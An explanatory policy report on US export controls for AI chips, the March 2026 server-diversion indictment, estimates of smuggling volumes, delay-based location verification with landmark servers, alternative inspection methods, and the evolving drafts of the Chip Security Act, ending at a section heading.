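# Location verification for exported AI chips and its possible use in domestic compute oversight

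## Chip export controls and the difficulty of tracing smuggled chips

Location verification means any method of confirming where an exported AI chip is, from an inspector's visit to a signal from the chip itself. The chips concerned are data-centre processors powerful enough to fall under US export controls, such as Nvidia's H100 or its newer Blackwell series. Companies use thousands of them at a time to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, but smugglers still take them there. Since May 2025, Congress has been considering whether chips sold abroad must come with some means of checking their location. The main bill is the Chip Security Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers were circulating revised text from it and several other chip bills that month, to add chip restrictions to the National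 Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence bill.

### The rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs and enforces US export controls. The department first imposed controls on advanced chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power. The official reason is military. Commerce restricts goods that could add to another country's military potential or to nuclear proliferation, and it has formally determined that transferring this much computing capability to China poses an unacceptable risk, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Members of Congress tend to speak of an AI race instead. Brian Mast, the Republican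 chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing that China would likely overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

The controls work through export licences, which give the government's permission to send a controlled item to a stated destination and buyer. The exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a policy such as "presumption of denial", where the applicant should expect a refusal, or "case-by-case review", where the outcome is open. Re-export, the onward movement of goods from one foreign country to another, also requires a licence. A server that has lawfully reached Malaysia therefore still needs a US licence before anyone ships it to Shenzhen. Most of what people call chip smuggling is diversion, which means moving a legally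 exported chip to a place or user for which it had no authorisation.

For three years the rules mostly tightened, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but still well suited to training large models. On 13 January 2026 BIS moved it and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions. Applicants had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from American users. They also had to screen the buyer, disclose prospective remote users and prevent unauthorised outsiders from using the chips over the internet. Shipments to China could not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users, and the chips had to pass through a testing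 laboratory in the United States, where a 25% tariff was due. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit much of this once the chips are in China.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, suppliers to Chinese companies sought permission under the new policy to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to House committee records described in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, which includes other chips besides the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

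On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The shipments had faced obstacles from Beijing as well as Washington. Beijing had been restricting H200 imports to push Chinese firms towards domestic processors, and some 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting its permission.

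At the end of 2026, a licensing route for the H200 existed, but almost no chips were being exported through it. The H200 policy had never covered Blackwell chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department also issued an interim rule on another gap in the controls, which was that Chinese developers could rent time on restricted chips in overseas data centres. This is a separate problem from smuggling, because the chips may be at the location listed in their paperwork.

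### One chip's route from designer to data centre

An Nvidia chip bound for a customer in Southeast Asia can pass through several companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chip to Nvidia's design, and a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo installs it in a server. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server builder. Otherwise, the server goes to a distributor, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. There are only a few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely deal with end customers. They sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world, and a reseller sells the server to whoever runs the data centre.

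BIS has reasonably good information about the start of this route. Exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves the United States, and BIS can read these filings. If the sale needs a licence, BIS also has the application, which lists quantities and end users. These shipment records show what a buyer has received over time, but not what is in the buyer's building today. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require a foreign data centre to keep an inventory log. The exception Avellar and Grunewald mention is a class of approved operators, the Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep logs and report twice a year.

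BIS therefore loses track of the chip around its first resale abroad. A reseller may pass the server to a second firm in the same country, and that firm may ship it elsewhere. Some of these transfers break US law, but BIS isn't notified when they happen. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which suggests that no such requirement was in place.

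Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert it. An exporter must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to the chips abroad, but this liability is harder to enforce. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign firm by itself, but a criminal case needs an indictment and an extradition. Tracing the chip through a foreign firm's books may be impractical unless that firm's government cooperates.

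### The March 2026 indictment

The largest criminal case so far closely fits this pattern. On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) records that Super Micro has acknowledged the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. The company is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

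According to the Department of Justice, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the court papers, to order servers as though for its own use. The manufacturer shipped the servers, which were often assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, and no one involved had a licence to export them to China.

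Each recorded step up to Company-1 looked like an ordinary sale, which made the scheme hard for BIS to detect. In hindsight, the physical evidence gave it away, since prosecutors say that Company-1 had nowhere near the capacity to store or use what it was buying. As Company-1's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff put holds on shipments, and Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. The Commerce Department's inspection came in December 2025, about seven months after the largest shipments that prosecutors describe, and prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived the inspectors.

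The headline figure of $2.5 billion in smuggled servers is an upper estimate. It is the approximate value of all the servers Company-1 bought between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of Company-1's orders ended up there, so Epoch AI counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion as diverted.

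In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (The Indian Express). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

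### The bureau's staff and budget

BIS is a small agency for this work. Its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in fiscal year 2024, according to the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. The GAO also found that the bureau had no long-term plan for its workforce. Those positions cover every kind of controlled technology, and much of the recent funding went to the controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. When the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* argued for a bigger budget, the licensing side had 218 employees for more than 30,000 applications a year, or about 140 per employee.

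The Bureau of Industry and Security's budget has been growing, though by less than the administration wanted. It was $191 million in mid-2025. For fiscal year 2026, the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions, enough to more than double the number of export control officers posted abroad, among other things. Congress enacted $235 million, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. The servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 were worth more than twice the bureau's whole budget for the year.

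For fiscal year 2027 the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. According to Torres Trade Law, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July that investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would leave a gap, and they favour ways of checking that do not need many more officials.

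### How many chips reach China

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled, and the published estimates are best read as ranges. The most cited number, 140,000 chips in 2024, is the median estimate in a June 2025 CNAS study, which gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The study used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with each uncertain input drawn at random to produce a spread of possible totals. It modeled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad as fronts, buy large lots from server builders or chip makers, and re-export a portion. The study took inputs such as order sizes from press reports where possible.

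CNAS describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock on offer implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

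The newest estimate is higher. Epoch AI put the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity. One B200 counts for more than one H100, so the number of physical chips is smaller.) At the median, smuggling would account for about a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch AI reached the figure by two routes and blended them:

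- The diversion route starts from public allegations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It marks them down for claims that may be false or overstated, then scales them up for smuggling that nobody detected. The median is about 530,000.
- The resale route multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume that each one handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers. The median is about 700,000.

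The weakest input to Epoch AI's model is the share of smuggling that is detected. The central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. Because the model in effect divides by this share, its estimate is eight times as high at 10% as at 80%.

| Estimate | Period | Physical chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
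| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These are the figures as Epoch AI tabulates them; ChinaTalk is a publication on Chinese technology and policy. The three estimates corroborate one another less than they appear to, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions for much of its resale model. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of allegations, and no court has yet tested the claims behind most of that amount. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, which seems a little strong given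 that its interval begins at 290,000.

Nvidia's public statements have been much more dismissive. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a visit to Taiwan in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He argued that the machines weigh nearly two tons and are easy to keep track of. Kessler contradicted him before Congress, according to Quartz: "It's happening. It's a fact." After a second set of indictments in 2026, over an alleged plan to ship servers to China through Thailand, Nvidia said that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia may well be right about the Thai plan, but its statement is not relevant to Company-1. Huang's denial was hard to defend when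 he made it and is harder to defend now that Sun has pleaded guilty. The evidence shows that smuggling occurs, but its scale remains highly uncertain.

That uncertainty is one argument for location verification. CNAS recommended that chip designers add a software feature that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China, partly to catch smugglers and partly to find out how much smuggling there is. One version times a chip's reply to a server at a known location. Lau and colleagues report that by November 2026 Nvidia had announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

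### The same tool inside the United States

Many AI chips never leave the United States, and some people who worry about advanced AI would like the government to be able to track those as well as exported ones. Domestic compute oversight means government power to know about or restrict the use of large amounts of AI computing inside the United States. Unlike export control, it targets American companies on American soil, and it has a different legal basis. Tang and Tran describe a working group of specialists who thought it "quite doable" to limit who may use chips in overseas data centres, because the government can attach such limits to the export itself. The group thought data centres in the United States were more complex, even if the aim was only to restrict foreign customers who log in from abroad. A chip that goes from a server builder to a data centre in Virginia needs no export licence,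 so the government has no licence to attach conditions to.

Could a mechanism built to show that a chip is not in China also be used to measure or govern domestic computing? Would China hawks, the politicians and analysts whose priority is denying China strategic technology, still support it if it were used that way?

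## How a chip's location can be checked from a distance

Delay-based location verification narrows down where a chip could be by timing its reply to a message. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a request over the internet and times the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a very quick reply must have come from somewhere close. Brass and Aarne proposed the method for AI chips in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They judged it hard to falsify and, though much less precise than satellite positioning, precise enough to help enforce export controls, which depend mainly on which country a chip is in.

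### A signed answer to a fresh request

An unsigned technical memo with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how the exchange could work in practice. It draws on interviews with seven professors, several of whom have published methods for locating computers over the internet.

The manufacturer first stores a secret key in each chip. The key is a long number that nobody outside the chip should ever learn, and it comes with a certificate that lets others check the chip's signatures. When a chip uses its key to prove its identity or state, engineers call the proof attestation. Advanced AI chips can already do this, as Dorsey notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). The location check adds a clock:

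1. The server that houses the chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark. Firewalls normally block such traffic, so the data centre has to allow it.
2. The landmark sends a fresh request, containing a random number that it has never used before, and starts timing.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops timing and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
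5. Whoever runs the system converts the time into a distance and compares the result with the site where the chip is supposed to be.

The random number stops anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip the answer came from. Without them, a reply to the landmark would show only that some computer was nearby.

Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone because they are designed for bulk arithmetic rather than general computing, so the ordinary processor in the same server has to handle the connection. That processor should only relay messages that the AI chip has signed, and should be unable to sign them itself. Some newer products put the two processors side by side, which limits how far apart they can be.

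Congestion can slow a message, so one measurement is rarely enough. In the unsigned memo's design, each landmark typically repeats the exchange about 20 times and keeps only the shortest time, which is the closest to the true travel time.

### What the delay proves

Let t be the time between the request and the answer, v the speed of the signal, and d the distance from the landmark to the chip. The signal has to travel out and back, so d cannot be more than half the distance that a signal covers in time t:

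d ≤ v·t/2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, which is the realistic speed for internet traffic. Nothing can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, so using that speed gives a looser bound on the chip's distance that holds whatever equipment carries the signal.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's signed answer after 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.005 s / 2 = 500 km away if the signal travels at fibre speed, or 750 km if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, takes at least 26 milliseconds in fibre or 17 in a vacuum. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, as long as its key is still secret and the landmark is trustworthy.

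A circle with a 500 km radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. If someone had moved it from the Singapore building named in its licence to Malaysia, this measurement would not reveal the move, only that the chip was not in China.

If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the bound at fibre speed grows to 4,000 km, which includes both Singapore and Shenzhen. The chip may be in China, or it may be near the landmark on a congested line. Internet traffic often takes a roundabout route, and a busy server may hold a message before passing it on. Each extra millisecond, including any the chip spends producing its signature, makes the chip look 100 km further away than it is. The forum post *AI Compute Governance* identifies changing congestion as a source of false alarms for this reason.

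These effects can only lengthen the delay, and no signal can arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast answer proves that the chip is near. A slow answer doesn't show where the chip is, so BIS cannot use one to prove that a chip is in China. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on the owner, who can use a fast answer to show that the chip is elsewhere. If an owner's chips never answer quickly, the cause may be a poor connection, though BIS would have reason to ask. The memo recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only when the suspicious pattern persists.

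The method is weakest close to a border. If a data centre were 50 km from Chinese territory, with a landmark next door, the chip's answer would have to return within half a millisecond to rule out China at fibre speed. Ordinary network equipment and the chip's own signing time could easily use that up, leaving a chip on the permitted side unable to prove it was there. The Singapore example left plenty of room for such delays. The memo singles out the areas between Taiwan and China and between South Korea and North Korea as needing an especially dense set of landmarks.

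### Narrowing the area with several landmarks

The chip's response time to each landmark places it within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If the chip that answered the Singapore landmark in 5 milliseconds also answered one in Kuala Lumpur in 1 millisecond, it would be within 100 km of Kuala Lumpur, assuming the signal travels at fibre speed, and so in Malaysia.

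The physical bound usually allows far too great a distance, because cables don't run in straight lines and networks add delays. Landmarks can get a tighter estimate by timing messages to one another over known distances. The memo uses the procedure of Sheng and colleagues (2024), who fit a curve to these measurements so that about 95% of them fall below it. The curve gives the greatest plausible distance for any given delay. This estimate is less certain than the physical bound, which cannot fail if the keys and clocks are sound, because about one in twenty of the measurements used to fit the curve lies beyond it. An official who wants to rule out China as a chip's location should prefer the physical bound where it is good enough, and use the statistical estimate to decide where to look more closely.

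The published accuracy figures are for statistical estimates. According to the memo, Kohls and Diaz achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe in 2022, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers, and Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. A median error of 100 km means that half the estimates were off by more than that. Neither result is from Southeast Asia, where the smuggling routes in recent cases run. Internet providers in less developed regions sometimes send domestic traffic through another country, which makes delays a less reliable guide to distance. The memo acknowledges that accuracy in the permitted countries still needs testing.

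Other kinds of geolocation could supplement the timing. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but a data centre would have to install antennas. For sites near a border, the memo suggests authenticated satellite signals, which are harder to forge than ordinary ones. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a different method, in which neighbouring systems regularly check that the others are still there. This would show that a group of machines had stayed together, but not where they were.

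### The H100 prototype and the cost estimates

A basic version already works on Nvidia's H100. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill of that name, credits it to "a small team of data center security experts" without naming them. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Neither source gives a measured error for it. The Foundation does cite a median accuracy of about 60 miles, but this is almost the same as the 100 km that Kohls and Diaz reported for ordinary computers. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can sign and return a timed request, but much weaker evidence of how accurately a worldwide network would locate hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might not want to cooperate.

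According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia's chips already have the communication hardware needed for location verification, so the company could add the function by updating their firmware (the low-level software that controls a device). Nvidia has since added a location check, based partly on network delay, to its Fleet Intelligence software, as CafeF reports in *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026).

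The usual cost estimate, from Avellar and Grunewald, is under $1 million for firmware development and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. According to Transformer, the annual range is based on 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. Operators could rent these servers from existing cloud companies rather than build new data centres.

In 2024, IAPS gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. That would not pay for one year of even the smallest landmark network in the later estimate, so the two estimates cannot describe the same system. The later estimate is the better guide to what a global scheme would need.

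Even $12.5 million is only about 5% of BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the chipmakers to run the landmarks. However, their two items don't include the expense of data centres configuring their networks or of someone investigating the alerts. Both estimates also trace back to Brass and Aarne, who proposed the method, so the newer paper does not independently confirm the older one.

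In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*. The report concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", which is less optimistic than IAPS's description of "relatively cheap" two years earlier.

### Inspections, cameras and recalls

Unlike a timing system, inspectors on site can compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with BIS's records, look at the racks and interview the staff. They can find missing chips, and they may notice that a building could never have held everything its owner bought. The visits take a lot of labour and intrude on the operator, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has raised suspicion. On-site audits are also the natural choice for data centres with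 no internet connection, a use that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group campaigning for the Chip Security Act, emphasises.

The Super Micro case shows how an inspection can go wrong. According to the indictment, the defendants replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify people's credentials and check that the equipment runs. They add that a powered-on chip could confirm its identity by attestation, which would have been hard for the defendants to fake because a replica has no key to sign with.

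Checking chips by video is cheaper than visiting them. Fixed cameras can watch the chips continuously, or an auditor can direct staff as they walk through the building with a camera, asking them to open a particular rack or hold up a code to show that the video isn't a recording. In arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses sealed cameras to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed cameras at stands for testing missile engines. The Agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Cameras in a declared data centre would similarly miss chips in a second building. Staging is also easier over video than in person. Avellar and Grunewald rate both video methods as moderately effective.

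They rate random return requests more highly. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country first. Sampling works well when many chips are missing. If half of a site's chips were missing, five random requests would include at least one of them 97% of the time. If only 5% were missing, BIS would need about 60 requests for a 95% chance of including one.

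Data centres already replace faulty chips, so a recall may be less disruptive than it sounds. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend substitutes while it examined the originals. The larger burden would fall on the government, which would need secure storage and trained staff at its posts abroad, plus a registry showing who owns each chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

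The least burdensome option is to have the exporter or owner certify where the chips are, supported by invoices, shipping papers and inventory lists. This costs little and isn't intrusive. It can expose careless sellers and contradictory records, but Avellar and Grunewald think that document checks alone work only against people of low to moderate sophistication. Certification is more useful when the company has to explain how it knows where the chips are. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how, in 2025, BIS made one class of approval for foreign data-centre operators depend on their ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and explicitly mentioned delay-based verification.

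| Method | Cost | Intrusiveness | What it can detect | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High: staff and travel for every visit | High | Missing or fake equipment; buildings too small for the orders | High |
| Video inspection | Lower than a visit | Moderate | Missing equipment in the areas on camera | Medium |
| Random return request | Shipping, storage and trained staff | Moderate | Any requested chip that the owner cannot produce in time | High |
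| Company certification | Low | Low | Contradictory or incomplete records | Low |
| Delay-based verification | Mostly the fixed cost of landmarks | Low | Connected chips that cannot show they are near their site | High |

The effectiveness ratings come from Avellar and Grunewald, whose closest category to company certification is document checks. CSET's assessment is stricter. Only physical inspections and delay-based verification passed its tests of verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Video, inventory software, recalls by mail, satellite positioning and attempts to infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to all fell short on security.

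The two reports disagree mainly about how much security is enough. Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could defeat it. That standard is reasonable for a second or third check, and video meets it. CSET's stricter standard makes more sense for a method that a company could choose as its only check, since smugglers would pick the weakest one.

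CSET also compared the costs of the two methods that passed. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be likely to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than landmarks in any scenario. This is probably partly because every inspection requires another trip, whereas a landmark can check additional chips at little extra cost. CSET expects the landmarks' advantage to grow as companies deploy more chips.

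That result depends on the range of assumptions behind the scenarios, and diverted chips per dollar is an incomplete measure. An alert from a landmark means BIS lacks confirmation that a chip is where it should be, and someone still has to find out why. CSET therefore recommends combining delay-based verification with physical inspections to follow up on the alerts.

The reports also differ on who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald assign the landmarks to chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD. CSET would give them to a BIS-certified third party, because chipmakers have a conflict of interest when they report on their own customers. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. At the start, CSET would let companies choose among methods that meet its four criteria, so that BIS could see what works before mandating anything.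 CSET has the better argument about the landmarks, because chipmakers must write the firmware but don't need to run the landmarks as well.

### Technical limits

The calculation assumes that only the right chip can use its key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key, and smugglers do have physical access. Their proposed remedy is to identify each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware. In small-scale tests their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, which is encouraging but far from a trial on a commercial fleet. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat protection against tampering as an open research problem for this whole family of technologies. (A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function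 built into or beside a chip that helps to verify or enforce a rule about its use.)

The landmarks need protection too, because anyone who controlled one could falsify its measurements. A well-designed network can tolerate a few compromised landmarks if the rest are sound. Skilled operators can also manipulate network delays, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that such operators could evade the method. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that even an imperfect check would deter large smuggling projects, because they would have to falsify the locations of many thousands of chips at once. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added difficulty would deter. CSET believes the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

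Even without tampering, delay-based verification cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has no power or connection and so cannot respond to a landmark. In the Super Micro case, the method could not have tracked the servers during their alleged journey to China. The first sign of a problem would have come later, when chips that should have been running in Southeast Asia did not respond.

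A chip's failure to respond is informative only if someone knows which chips should be responding. Avellar and Grunewald propose pairing the system with a registry of chips, their owners and their approved sites, as does the unsigned memo. Owners would also have to report when they sold a chip, retired it or took it offline for a legitimate reason. The memo raises the possibility of chips that slow down or stop working after failed checks, but only once the system has proved accurate and secure. While false alarms are still possible, a bad connection could cause an honest owner's chip to shut down.

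A location check shows a chip's approximate region but gives no access to its workloads or data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents this as a protection for customers. These limits also mean that the check cannot detect a Chinese company renting chips in a permitted country, or replace workload verification, which checks what a chip computes.

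## What the Chip Security Act requires, from the 2025 bill to the 2026 defence bill

The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to ensure that exported advanced AI chips have a way to detect diversion. Its sponsors have kept that aim since May 2025 but have rewritten most of the details, and the later texts give Commerce much more freedom to decide what companies must do. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill but had not released the final wording. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the Act had changed very little in the negotiations. Until the text appears, an amendment that the House sponsor filed in June 2026 is a good guide to the likely requirements, although the negotiators also had a separate Senate version to work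 from.

### The bills of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 1705, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), with seven original cosponsors, four of them Democrats.

The two bills have almost identical wording. Each gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require that covered chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before they went abroad. The Act defines a chip security mechanism broadly, as a measure in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical security measure. The duty itself was fairly strict, because the product had to be fitted with a mechanism that verified location before it left. A yearly visit to the buyer's building would have been hard to reconcile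 with that wording.

The duty applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An in-country transfer happens when a chip gets a new user or a new use inside the same foreign country. The duty therefore covered a first resale between two firms in one country, which is when BIS tends to lose track of a chip.

The bills identified the chips by export control classification numbers, the codes Commerce assigns to controlled goods. The main ones are 3A090, for advanced chips, and 4A090, for computers that contain them. Anyone with an export licence for such a product would have had to report "credible information" that it was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The bills would also have let Commerce check the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of each one's location and user, but neither they nor any later version required Commerce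 to keep that record.

The most far-reaching provision was a study that could lead to much stronger controls on exported chips than a location check. Within a year, Commerce had to assess further mechanisms, including workload verification and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could mean slowing them down or switching them off. The study could also consider whatever would advance "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Commerce Secretary thought appropriate. If Commerce decided that a mechanism was appropriate, it had two years to make it compulsory on exported chips. The Senate bill required Commerce to do this work with the Defense Department, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, as Huizenga introduced it, gave the department no such role.

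### Audits, certifications and a longer deadline

Two months later the House sponsors had a gentler version. A draft substitute (a text meant to replace the whole bill) dated 15 July 2025, again called the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), moved the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and listed what would count as a mechanism:

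- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips and has kept them under continuous, secure control;
- "ping-based location verification", which is the delay-based method;
- any other mechanism that Commerce believes can verify location "with significant confidence".

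The certification option would suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, since it could count its chips instead of connecting them to landmarks. Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, could not have used this option, because it was not American and could not have truthfully certified where its servers were.

On 29 August the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) proposed adding a revised version of Huizenga's draft to that year's defence bill. The revision dropped workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the study. Commerce would instead develop incentives, such as faster licensing, for companies to adopt better mechanisms, though it would still have to require any enhancement it identified.

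The August text was unfinished. It gave Commerce two years to complete the study but required the results within one. Beside the clause on Commerce's record, the drafters had left a question: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The attempt to attach the Act to the defence bill evidently failed, because the Act was still before a House committee the following March.

Both summer drafts also let Commerce waive the requirements if foreign chips without such mechanisms became a problem. Commerce would first have to try a Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It would then have to give Congress seven days' notice of the waiver.

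### The committee text and the June 2026 amendment

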